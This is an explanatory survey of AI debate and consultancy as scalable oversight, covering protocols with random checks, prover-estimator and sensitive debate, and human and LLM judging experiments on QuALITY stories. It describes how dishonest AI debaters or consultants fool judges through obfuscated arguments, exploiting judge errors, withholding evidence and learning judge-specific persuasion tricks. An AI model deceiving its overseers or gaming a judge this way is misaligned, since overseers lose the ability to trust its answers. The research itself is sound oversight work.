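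In a comment on the post, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment when the true answers to many questions are unknown. Irving offered two approaches. Sometimes a team with more expertise and time can give more accurate answers, which provides some evidence about ε if μ is known. Otherwise, designers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that the second approach was not ideal. It measures how large ε can be before progress stops, which may have little to do with how often the judge is wrong. If the judge errs on 3% of questions and progress stops when ε exceeds 1%, designers will settle on an ε just below 1% without any warning that this is too low.

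Dai also questioned which arguments are robust at all. In Dai's example, the judge can tell whether any computer program eventually halts, and the debate is about one program. The answers that bear on that program are a tiny share of all possible answers, so Bob can overrule every one of them. Alice then loses unless she can prove her case without the judge. Irving did not address this example in reply.

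The problem also arises with ordinary questions. If 2,000 out of a million natural questions concern a particular drug, Bob can reject them all with an allowance of 1%. Restricting μ to questions about the drug would prevent this, but the designer would have to assume that the judge is reliable about that drug. Dai asked whether Bob chooses his classifier after seeing the main question, and in the snapshot version he does. Making him choose earlier would weaken the attack, but the classifier that wins Bob the most debates overall might miss some of the judge's real errors.

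Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that people make more mistakes when tired, rushed or manipulated, and that manipulation can push their mistakes in a chosen direction. Irving assumes the judge gets each question either right or wrong. But a debater who can flatter the judge or wear them down may cause errors on questions the judge would otherwise answer correctly.

### One prover and random checks

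In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) present four protocols that use a single prover and no opponent. They doubt that designers can count on having two equally able models, one of which is truthful. Three of the protocols require the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the judge's answers is changed. The fourth drops this requirement and needs only one query, but it works only if the judge's answers follow a low-degree polynomial.

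One of the protocols for robust computations relies on cryptography and has four steps:

1. The prover carries out the computation and makes a table of every question for the judge, with its answer.
2. The prover sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the table, which makes it infeasible to change an entry later.
3. The prover gives a short proof that the answers in the table lead to the claimed result.
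4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and the judge checks whether their answers are right.

If at most a fraction ε of the entries is false, robustness guarantees that the result is still correct. If a larger fraction is false, *n* random checks miss every false entry with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If more than ε = 1% of the table's entries are false, 299 random checks find at least one of them with at least 95% probability, whether the table has ten thousand entries or ten billion. The formula 2/ε prescribes only 200 checks, which find a false entry about 87% of the time when 1% are false. To reach 95%, the verifier needs roughly 3/ε checks.

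Random checks also remove one of the main dangers of the tree debate, which is that a debater could lead the judge to a question the judge gets wrong. The verifier chooses which entries to check, and no single check decides the result in the prover's favour.

### The judge's errors and the prover's lies share one allowance

The theorem assumes that the judge's answers are correct. If some are not, the prover can copy them into the table, and they will pass every check. Suppose the result can survive 3% wrong answers, compared with the truth, and the judge is wrong on 2% of the entries. That leaves only 1% for lies that the checks miss:

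| Entries the judge gets wrong | Allowance left for lies | Checks needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 2% | 149 |
| 2% | 1% | 299 |
| 2.9% | 0.1% | 2,995 |

As the judge's error rate approaches 3%, the number of checks grows without limit in a large enough table. Above 3%, even checking every entry doesn't guarantee a correct result, because the judge's errors alone may change it.

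The checks cannot distinguish a lie from a true answer that the judge gets wrong. If the judge errs on 2% of entries, a prover who filled the table with true answers would pass all 299 checks only about 0.2% of the time. The prover has to predict the judge's answers, including the mistakes, to be accepted. The verifier could accept a few mismatches, but a dishonest prover could then lie on that many of the checked entries.

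The prover may also be able to influence the judge's error rate, because in many computations earlier answers determine later questions. A few early lies could therefore fill the rest of the table with questions that the judge gets wrong. Because of this gap between natural and induced questions, the 2% in the example has to hold for every table the prover could produce. If the input alone determines all the questions, the prover has no such influence.

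### Rewinding the prover

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fingerprint with a technique like Irving's snapshot. The verifier saves the prover's state once the table is fixed and restores it before each question, so the prover cannot adapt its answers to earlier questions. The protocol needs no cryptography and works even against a prover with unlimited computing power. It fails if the prover can store information somewhere the verifier does not reset.

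This version requires robustness only on the current input. A vote of 600 to 400 can pass even if the same procedure would be fragile on another input, where the vote is 501 to 499.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on handwritten digits, using a classifier that sees six pixels at a time, like the judge in the 2018 debates. Each computation determined whether most of a large number of six-pixel views of an image pointed to a given digit. The number of views ranged from 256 to about 67 million, but the median number of judge queries stayed between 74 and 80. The chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. So few queries were enough because the votes were lopsided. In the median computation, about 30% of the answers could change without changing the result.

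The classifier often misread single views, so the majority vote had to correct for many errors. But the researchers used only images on which the vote gave the correct digit by a clear margin. If the classifier misread most views of an image, the protocol would confirm the wrong digit with equal confidence, because it verifies only the outcome of the vote, not which digit the image shows.

### When a single answer can change the result

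No proof system of this kind can handle every computation. Chen, Kalai and Xi credit this result to Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, and explain it with a computation whose output depends on every answer from the judge being right. Suppose the question is whether the number of yes answers among a million is odd. A single false answer reverses the output, and a verifier that checks 299 answers at random would find it only 0.03% of the time. The verifier would have to check 950,000 answers to find it with 95% probability.

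A second debater who knew which answer was false could point to it, and the judge would need to check only that one. This is the main advantage of debate over a single prover, but it depends on the judge being right about the disputed answer, and a dishonest debater will dispute one that the judge gets wrong. For computations this fragile, debate cannot make up for the judge's errors, though it can save the judge a great deal of work.

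Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest that many tasks could be made robust through redundancy, such as by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works less well for one of their motivating examples, a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. Suppose there are 1,000 clauses and several people judge each one. Changing just over half the answers about a single clause is enough to change the overall result. The result is therefore guaranteed to hold only if less than 0.05% of all answers change, however many people judge each clause. Random checking would take at least about 6,000 judge queries, while asking one person about each clause would take only 1,000.

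Redundancy also does not correct a misunderstanding that most of the people share. It works better for conclusions that rest on a total or an average, where no small group of answers matters much. Fractional block sensitivity measures how easily errors in a few sub-claims overturn a conclusion, and prover–estimator debate needs arguments that are stable in a related sense. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough for their protocols.

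## Arguments that survive small errors in their steps

When one wrong answer among a million can reverse a result, debate exposes the error only if Bob knows where to look. In the prime-counting debate he always does, because he can count the primes in each half himself. But debaters with limited time and skill often know that an argument must be wrong without knowing which step is wrong.

### Flaws that neither side can find

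Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), called this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two unknown primes. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. She picks a dividing point and says that the number has no factor below it and none above it. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, so he knows that one of Alice's two statements is false. He can't always tell which one, because if he could, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor, and nobody knows how to factor a number this size.

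The problem also came up with ordinary questions. Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems before human judges, and as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every problem they studied. The debater picks a sub-claim that an honest person might make and that has a roughly even chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, then does the same with another. After enough rounds, the debater has probably assumed enough false sub-claims to support a false conclusion. The debater doesn't know which sub-claims are false, and an equally able opponent may not either.

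Ruling against Alice whenever Bob says there must be an error somewhere doesn't help, because a dishonest Bob can say the same about a sound argument. In both cases the judge sees a long argument that one side calls reliable and the other calls flawed, and finds nothing wrong with the few steps there is time to check. In some of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge would have needed to be at least 99% sure of a final claim to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

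They concluded that one can trust a large argument only if random checks would find its flaws, either because the argument is still small enough or because overturning it takes many flaws. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making one debater write out every step, but this takes more work than following a single path through the argument.

### Letting Bob be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) has Bob estimate probabilities instead of finding the flaw. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each sub-claim is true. Alice then picks the sub-claim where she thinks Bob's estimate is furthest off, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that sub-claim down in turn. Bob's estimates for the new sub-claims imply a probability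 for the old one. If this differs from his earlier estimate in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference and Bob loses it. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces Bob's estimates.

Suppose Alice makes an argument with ten steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Bob gives each step a 90% probability of being true. He states each probability conditional on the earlier answers, so he can still express his certainty that one of the ten is false. If Alice says that 90% is too low for some step, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time out of ten, for an average of zero. Saying that 90% is too high also averages zero. Alice therefore gets no advantage over Bob from a flaw she can't find herself.

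The difficulty is now with honest arguments. If Alice gives a sound argument with 100 necessary steps, Bob can insist that one of them is false, giving each step a 99% probability of being true and the conclusion 0%. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, yet Alice can't point to an error larger than one percentage point in any step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. In the current version of their definition, an argument is ρ-stable if a Bob who is wrong by at most ε about each sub-claim can be wrong by at most ρε about the conclusion. The 100-step argument has ρ = 100. (A revision of the paper in July 2026 also corrected an error in the original main theorem.)

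The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round so that Bob can't gain from an early lie. Suppose ρ = 4 and the judge decides after a single round of sub-claims. Alice's opening reward is 1/16 of the probability Bob gives her answer, the round of sub-claims has weight 1/4, and the judge's verdict has weight 1. If her answer is right but Bob gives it only 60%, he saves 0.4/16, or 0.025. If his probabilities for the sub-claims then imply that her answer is certain, she gains 0.4/4, or 0.1. If they still imply 60%, stability means that he is wrong by at least 10 points about some sub-claim, and Alice gains 0.1 by picking it when the judge gives the right answer. Either way, Bob loses 0.1 to save 0.025.

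The guarantee holds only if Alice can answer every sub-claim in her argument, so it doesn't cover questions that she answers by intuition and can't break down. Catching Alice in a lie doesn't require her argument to be stable. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest making fragile arguments stable by taking a vote over many pieces of independent evidence. Catching lies then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol doesn't check. For example, 99 papers that rely on the same faulty dataset may all agree on a wrong answer.

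### A guarantee on average, against a known opponent

In the ten-step example, Bob's best probabilities are obvious. In general, he needs probabilities that Alice can't tell apart from the truth, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such probabilities exist and require not much more computation than Alice's own strategy. The proof holds Alice's strategy fixed, starts with uniform guesses for Bob, and adjusts them whenever a test that uses her strategy can distinguish them from the right answers. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test can distinguish them.

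A strategy for Bob built this way against one strategy of Alice's may fail against another, so the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as the leader. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against a Bob who has adapted to her current strategy.

The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. Bob's figures must be indistinguishable from the truth across the whole distribution of questions, but may be badly wrong on a particular one. In equilibrium, Alice answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly, though she could still answer every question of some rare kind incorrectly.

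Nobody can carry out the adjustments in the proof, because each one requires knowing the right answers. The proof therefore shows that a good Bob exists, but training has to find him. The bound on the computation he needs grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in each round, since he may need a probability for every combination of answers. Ten yes-or-no sub-claims have 1,024 combinations, and 99 have about 6 × 10²⁹.

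### A test with small language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train such a pair. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model. Each debate was about whether a given answer to a multiple-choice question on a long passage was correct. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged each final sub-claim by majority vote over several checks. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates on each claim per iteration. They updated the estimator every iteration to reduce the squared error between its probabilities and the judge's answers. They updated the prover by reinforcement learning only every fifth iteration, so it had at most about 20 updates.

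Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's behaviour stayed close to the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters also had rewards near zero, and the largest took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the three-billion version, the estimator put every sub-claim close to 50%, even though its input included the passage, and the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support.

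The theorem assumes that an honest prover can produce a stable argument and answer every step in it. The sample debate suggests that these models couldn't do either, so this failure doesn't count against the theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also say that the prover's payoff will stay low when those conditions fail, so a designer can see that training has not worked. The low rewards here are consistent with that prediction.

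The results are weak evidence against the training method. Guan and Hou call the failures structural rather than a matter of scale, but they also list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among the likely causes, and their experiment can't separate these explanations. Their abstract describes agents that learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with how little the prover changed. They also didn't measure obfuscation, the problem the protocol was designed for, so whether it helps with that remains unknown.

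### Objecting that an argument is too fragile

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) does not use Bob's probabilities. Alice answers the question, breaks it into sub-claims and states an answer to each. Everyone has agreed in advance how these answers determine the conclusion. Bob can then either show that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, in which case she loses at once, or pick a sub-claim for her to break down in the same way. After *d* rounds, the judge answers the final question, and Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

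Suppose it is agreed that a statistical assumption is justified if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. Alice claims the assumption is justified and says that 66 of the papers meet this test. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing anything about the papers, and have at least a 17/66 chance, about one in four, of picking a false one. But if Alice says that only 50 papers meet the test, one false statement is enough to make her conclusion wrong, and Bob may have to check all 50 to find it.

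Fractional block sensitivity, or ρ, extends this reasoning to other rules. Call a set of sub-claims critical if reversing all of Alice's answers in the set would reverse her conclusion. Give each of the *q* sub-claims a weight *t* of zero or more, in such a way that the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1. Then

ρ = the smallest possible value of *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*_q.

Bob picks each sub-claim with probability *t*/ρ, where *t* is the sub-claim's weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she answered wrongly form a critical set, because correcting them all would correct the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' measure of stability is the same quantity.

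In the majority example, every critical set contains at least 17 of the 66 papers. A weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is therefore enough, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If Alice says that *m* of the 99 papers support her, where *m* is at least 50, then

ρ = *m*/(*m* − 49).

The weights need not be equal. Suppose the assumption is justified only if, in addition, one particular dataset is genuine. Alice's statement about the dataset can overturn the conclusion by itself, so it needs a weight of 1. This raises ρ to about 4.9, and Bob should pick that statement about 20% of the time. If he chose at random among Alice's 67 supporting statements, he would pick it only 1.5% of the time. (An ε-robust computation corresponds to the special case of equal weights.)

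A false conclusion leads Bob to a false sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ in each round, so he reaches a false final claim with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1/64. Repeating the debate 191 times then catches a lie with 95% probability, although the full argument has 99³ = 970,299 final questions. The number of repetitions depends heavily on how much support Alice claims at each level:

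| Supporting sub-claims out of 99 | ρ | Runs needed for 95% detection, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | about 374,000 |
| 55 | 9.2 | about 2,300 |
| 60 | 5.5 | 485 |
| 66 | 3.9 | 174 |
| 80 | 2.6 | 50 |
| 99 | 2.0 | 22 |

With the smallest possible majority, Alice's case rests on only 50³ = 125,000 final claims, and checking all of them would take the judge less work than random sampling.

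### Honesty as a dominant strategy

If Alice can find an argument in which ρ stays within the limit at every step, and can answer all its sub-claims, she wins every run by telling the truth, whatever Bob does. If her answer is wrong, Bob can follow the sampling rule and beat her with probability at least 1/ρ^*d* in each run, whatever she does. Li and colleagues therefore describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters, since neither has to adapt to the other. The guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas the guarantee in prover–estimator debate holds only on average across questions.

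Bob's strategy is not quite dominant, because if he happened to know which sub-claim was false, he would do better to go straight to it. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be easier to train than a Stackelberg equilibrium. That seems plausible, but they report no experiments.

The limit on ρ also excludes many true answers. With 99 papers and a limit of 4, Alice needs at least 66 papers on her side, whether she argues for the claim or against it. If 34 to 65 papers support the claim, an honest Alice loses with either answer unless she can find a different argument.

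This gives Alice a reason to exaggerate. Suppose 60 papers support the claim and the judge checks whichever paper Bob picks, with no further rounds. Eleven runs are enough to catch a false conclusion about 95% of the time. If Alice truthfully says 60, Bob objects and she loses. If she says 66, six of her statements are false, though her conclusion would still be right, and she survives all 11 runs about 35% of the time. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a sufficiently stable argument exists.

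Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better if its only access to human judgement is by asking the judge questions. Suppose every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the final questions are all different. Reaching the right conclusion with probability at least 1 − δ then takes at least

(1 − 2δ)ρ^*d*

questions. With ρ = 4, three rounds and δ = 5%, that is 58 questions, compared with the protocol's 191 runs. The two figures match in how they grow with ρ and *d*, up to a constant factor for a fixed chance of error.

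The lower bound applies to the total number of questions that an honest Bob and the judge ask, treating them as one checker. It doesn't apply if Bob already knows where the flaw is, as he does in the original tree debates. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, but they don't say how.

### When the final verdicts are wrong

Li and colleagues define the right answer to a final question as whatever the judge says, and they don't analyse a judge who makes mistakes. They say that repetition will catch a wrong answer with high probability, but they don't spell out how to combine the results of the runs. Since a liar may lose only one run in 64, deciding by majority would miss nearly every liar, so a single loss must count as catching Alice.

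Under the single-loss rule, a judge who is wrong 1% of the time, independently in each run, would convict an honest Alice in 1 − 0.99¹⁹¹, or about 85%, of 191-run debates. Li and colleagues do not make this calculation, which goes beyond their assumptions. To keep wrongful convictions to 5%, the judge could make only about one mistake in 3,700 final questions, a far stricter standard than the 99% confidence that Barnes and Christiano thought unreasonable.

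A designer could count Alice's losses instead. With the same judge, an honest Alice loses 1% of runs and a liar loses at least 2.5%. Over 820 runs, convicting Alice if she loses 14 or more would catch about 95% of liars and convict about 4% of honest Alices. Random error therefore makes the debate more than four times as long, but the debate still works. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of rounds, because a lie becomes harder to find while the judge's error rate stays the same. With six rounds, similar accuracy would take about 1.9 million runs, compared with about 12,000 for a judge who made no mistakes.

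Counting losses doesn't correct for a judge who makes the same mistakes every time. Suppose the judge always rejects the same 1% of true final claims, scattered evenly through the argument. An honest Alice again loses about 1% of runs. An Alice who has learned which claims the judge rejects can avoid these losses by saying what the judge believes. If 70 of the 99 sub-claims support her at every level, she can give up a few and still have 66, so her overall conclusion is still right. But she earns more reward than an Alice who tells the truth about every sub-claim.

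Concentrated judge errors can let a debater defend a false claim without losing. Suppose that only 33 of the 99 sub-claims under any false claim are true, so that an honest Alice could easily win by rejecting the main claim. To defend it instead, she needs 66 sub-claims to appear true, so she must present 33 false ones as true. Each of those needs 33 false sub-claims of its own to be accepted, and the same holds at every level below. After three rounds, the judge has to accept 33³ = 35,937 false final claims, or 3.7% of the total. If the judge wrongly accepts exactly these claims, Alice wins every run. The same number of errors scattered at random would hardly help her.

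That is still much better protection than in the prime-counting debate, where a single misjudged number decides the result. But Alice chooses the sub-claims, so 3.7% of the questions in her argument may be a tiny share of the questions people normally ask. For example, if the judge can't recognise a common statistical mistake, Alice can look for a topic on which dozens of papers contain it. Whenever Bob checks one of those papers at random, the judge will approve it.

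## Debate and single advocacy before judges who have not read the text

The proof protocols reduce a dispute to small questions that the judge can answer. Most experiments with people and language models have used a looser format, in which the judge reads the whole exchange and decides who is right. To test this format, researchers need advocates who know more than the judge. The simplest way is to let only the advocates read the text that contains the answer.

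### A story the judge never sees

These experiments usually use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Debate researchers mostly use its science-fiction stories, which run to about 5,000 words, and keep only the hard questions. Most people who had 45 seconds to search the story got these questions wrong, while everyone with unlimited time got them right. The judge chooses between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Each debater, or the lone consultant, must defend a randomly assigned answer.

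The advocates can quote the story, and software marks which quotations are genuine. A genuine quotation therefore resembles a revealed pixel in the handwritten-digit debates, except that the advocates can also say whatever they like about it. General knowledge rarely helps the judge, because the stories are fiction.

### From null results to a gain

The first tests found no benefit from giving judges arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, had 14 writers produce short arguments for the right and wrong answers, each with up to three excerpts from the story. They then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between the answers, during which the workers could also search the story. Excerpts made the workers more accurate, but adding the arguments to the excerpts did not. Parrish, Trivedi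 and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments, and judges still did about as well without arguments as with them. In at least the first experiment, workers could click on an excerpt to go to that place in the story, so they could easily check the text and ignore the advocates.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reported the first positive result, with judges who could not see the story. Researchers recruited 19 people to debate and judge, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including 250 of quotation, and a consultant could write twice as much. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, against an estimated ceiling of 92.5%. The design differed from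 earlier ones in several ways, including debate length and the chance to ask questions, so it is unclear which change mattered most.

The judges' scores show another drawback of consultancy. A judge scored log₂ *p*, where *p* was the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so they would have done better in consultancies by stopping at once and reporting 50%, which would score −1. Someone who was right 74% of the time, and always reported 74%, would have scored about −0.83 before the penalty for extra rounds. That penalty averaged at most 0.2, so misplaced confidence must have lowered the consultancy scores by about another 0.2.

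When GPT-4 replaced the human advocates, debate lost its advantage, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was worse than humans at deceiving judges, who accepted the wrong answer in 13% of the consultancies where GPT-4 defended it and 40% of those where a human did.

### Better debaters and better consultants

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* tested how the advocates' persuasiveness affects the judge's accuracy. The researchers had a model write several versions of each argument, and a second model, which had not read the story either, picked the most persuasive. The judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

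In debates, this selection helped the side with the true answer more than the side with the false one, but the reverse was true in consultancies. The researchers suggest that assistant models already defend true answers well and false ones badly, so a consultant has more room to improve at lying.

Picking the best of 16 arguments leaves the model unchanged, so it is a mild test of what training would do. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, mention one earlier training attempt, in which an Anthropic researcher used reinforcement learning to train Claude for single-turn debates. That attempt did not find that judges became more accurate as the debaters got stronger.

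Arnesen and colleagues used Llama 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, as both debater and consultant. Their judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained to imitate human verdicts and then frozen. Training had four steps:

1. The model learned the format from transcripts of earlier debates or consultancies.
2. At each of its turns in a new game, it wrote two versions of its speech, and the game continued separately from each.
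3. The judge's confidence in the model's side at the end gave each version a score.
4. Training made the version with the higher score more likely.

In the last step, the target for debaters was to multiply the odds of the better version against the worse one by e^(14*d*), where *d* is the difference in the judge's confidence between the two. A difference of 10 percentage points roughly quadruples the odds. The target does not use the correct answers, so it rewards the model only for persuading the judge.

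Debate training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points on questions held out from training. Consultancy training also made the model more persuasive, raising the share of its answers that the judge accepted from 36% to about half, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

If accuracy stayed at its average of 68% throughout, those two figures imply that the judge accepted about 54% of true answers and 18% of false ones at the start, and about 68% and 32% at the end. Training increased the consultant's reward by raising both acceptance rates by 14 points, which nearly doubled the rate for false answers.

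| Study | Advocates | Judge | No advocate | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Same | GPT-4 | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Same | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
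| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3, average over training | GPT-4-Turbo, trained to judge | not given | 68% | 77% |

The rows come from different sets of questions, so only comparisons within a row are safe.

### Why one advocate is more dangerous before an agreeable judge

The lowest consultancy score in the table, 54%, is barely better than guessing. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this line of research, Julian Michael attributes the problem to the judge, which agreed with the consultant about 90% of the time. Language models trained to be helpful tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, which researchers call sycophancy.

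The log-odds model from the beginning shows how much harm this can do if the bias is a lean towards any speaker, again with strengths of 1 for the content and 2 for the bias. In a debate the lean cancels, so the judge is right 73% of the time. With a lone consultant it does not cancel, and the judge is right 95% of the time when the consultant defends the truth and 27% when the consultant lies, an average of 61%. If the consultant learns to double the lean, the average falls to 52%, even though the arguments contain as much information as before.

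In consultancy, no one has a reason to reveal that the consultant's claim lacks support. In a debate, the opponent gains by pointing this out. Even an opponent who doesn't mention it helps the judge by presenting evidence, because a confident speech without evidence looks worse next to one with evidence.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, taking the majority of three verdicts from the same judge widened the accuracy gap between debate and consultancy. It raised accuracy by 4 points in debates and lowered it by up to half a point in consultancies. We would expect this if the judge's errors were partly random in debates but mostly the same mistake repeated in consultancies.

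Arnesen and colleagues tried to remove the judge's bias toward the consultant before training their consultant. The original GPT-4-Turbo had sided with an untrained consultant 72% of the time, so they trained it on human verdicts until its confidence matched its accuracy. They also instructed the judge to reject an answer if an honest consultant would have had better evidence for it, which is the same inference buyers have to make about a silent seller.

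The consultant appears to have found some of the repaired judge's remaining weaknesses. Arnesen and colleagues showed the same speeches to GPT-4o, which had not been used in training. Across stages of training, the debaters' success with the two judges correlated at 0.98, while the consultants' correlated at 0.51. Much of what the consultant learned therefore seems to have been specific to the judge used in training. The debater may have learned some tricks too, but those also worked on GPT-4o.

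### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

A consultant in these experiments has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* presents this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains assistants on people's ratings, but acknowledges that a real assistant may be right much more often. Fabien Roger objected in March 2024 that forced lying makes consultancy an unfairly weak baseline. His post *Open consultancy: Letting untrusted AIs choose what answer to argue for*, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites, proposes letting the consultant choose its answer.

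A rough calculation shows how much it matters that the consultant was assigned its answer. If the GPT-4-Turbo judge believed the consultant 90% of the time and was right 54% of the time, it must have accepted about 94% of true answers and 86% of false ones. GPT-4-Turbo answers 92.5% of these questions correctly when it can read the story. If the consultant always defended the answer it thought right, and its mistakes were no more or less persuasive than other false answers, the judge would be right about 88% of the time, compared with 76% for debate.

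But a judge who simply agreed with this consultant every time would be right 92.5% of the time. The high score comes from assuming the consultant is honest, and honesty is what an oversight game is supposed to bring about. The assumption matters less with a judge who doesn't lean towards the speaker. The judge in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment ended up accepting about half of all answers, so by the same arithmetic it would be right about 68% of the time however often the consultant told the truth.

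Assigning advocates a side also means we can't see which side they would choose. Assuming honest and dishonest consultancies were equally common, the human judges accepted about 88% of the true answers and 40% of the false ones, so a consultant who wanted only to persuade them would usually do best by arguing for the true answer. For the GPT-4-Turbo judge, the gap between the two acceptance rates averaged only about 8 percentage points, so lying would probably have worked better on many questions. If the same consultant could identify those questions, they would lie on them and be honest on the rest.

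Forced lying is a reasonable way to test how much damage a deceptive model could do, but it exaggerates the benefit of adding an opponent for a designer who expects the model to be honest most of the time.

Arnesen and colleagues dealt with a different handicap of consultancy, that the judge hears only one side. They kept the forced assignment but added two stronger baselines. In ensembled consultancy, the judge assesses separate consultancies for the two answers, and the researchers average the results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both sets of speeches together, but neither advocate has seen the other's speeches.

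| Format | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% |
| Double consultancy | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Of the 9-point gap between single consultancy and debate, 4 points come from hearing a case for each answer and 3 from comparing the two cases directly. Only the remaining 2 depend on debaters being able to answer each other or having trained against an opponent.

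Another experiment helps separate those two explanations. When each advocate speaks only once, double consultancy and debate look the same to the judge and differ only in training. The two formats began with equal accuracy. In the second half of training, every version of the debater led to more accurate verdicts than every version of the consultant, although the difference was not statistically significant for the final consultant. Training against an opponent therefore seems to improve the arguments even when the advocates cannot reply to each other.

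### What a checked quotation proves

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, an advocate puts quoted words between markers, and software compares them with the story. The software labels the quotation verified if it directly matches a passage and unverified otherwise. The judge is instructed to trust only verified quotations. Arnesen and colleagues used similar labels. In the human debates, the judge saw genuine excerpts highlighted and could also read them in story order, which restored a little of their context.

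This check stops an advocate from passing off invented text as a line from the story, but only if the judge follows the instructions. Model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations anyway. The check also doesn't establish what a genuine line means. The line may be sarcastic or a character's lie, or the next paragraph may contradict it.

Arnesen and colleagues print a debate about why a family is travelling together. One side says they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a character who looks forward to having all the babies they want. The other says they are travelling to make money, and quotes the grandfather talking about who made a hundred million dollars. Only one answer can be correct, so at least one side is quoting the story to support a false answer.

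Each side in that debate also claims that the story never mentions the other's motive. A genuine quotation can disprove such a claim but cannot prove it. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to look for that quotation, whereas in a consultancy the judge has to ask for it, and a dishonest consultant can reply with something else. In 74% of the GPT-4-Turbo consultancies that human judges got wrong, they failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. When no contrary evidence appeared, they could not easily tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed. Checking quotations does not reveal what a consultant leaves out, so it protects a judge much better when there are two advocates.

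*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* provides the best evidence on what quotations contribute. It compares debates and consultancies that contain only arguments, only quotations, or both. In both formats, the judge was least accurate with arguments alone. Surprisingly, it was much more accurate with quotations alone than with both, so the advocates' explanations helped the wrong answer more than the right one. The main experiments kept the explanations because they make the exchange easier for people to read and closer to how people use language models.

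This experiment measures the value of quoting, but isolating the value of checking would require a fourth version in which advocates can quote freely and no software marks which quotations are real. The researchers expect that without the check, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the judge couldn't find out. That seems right for a judge who can see nothing else, but it is still a prediction.

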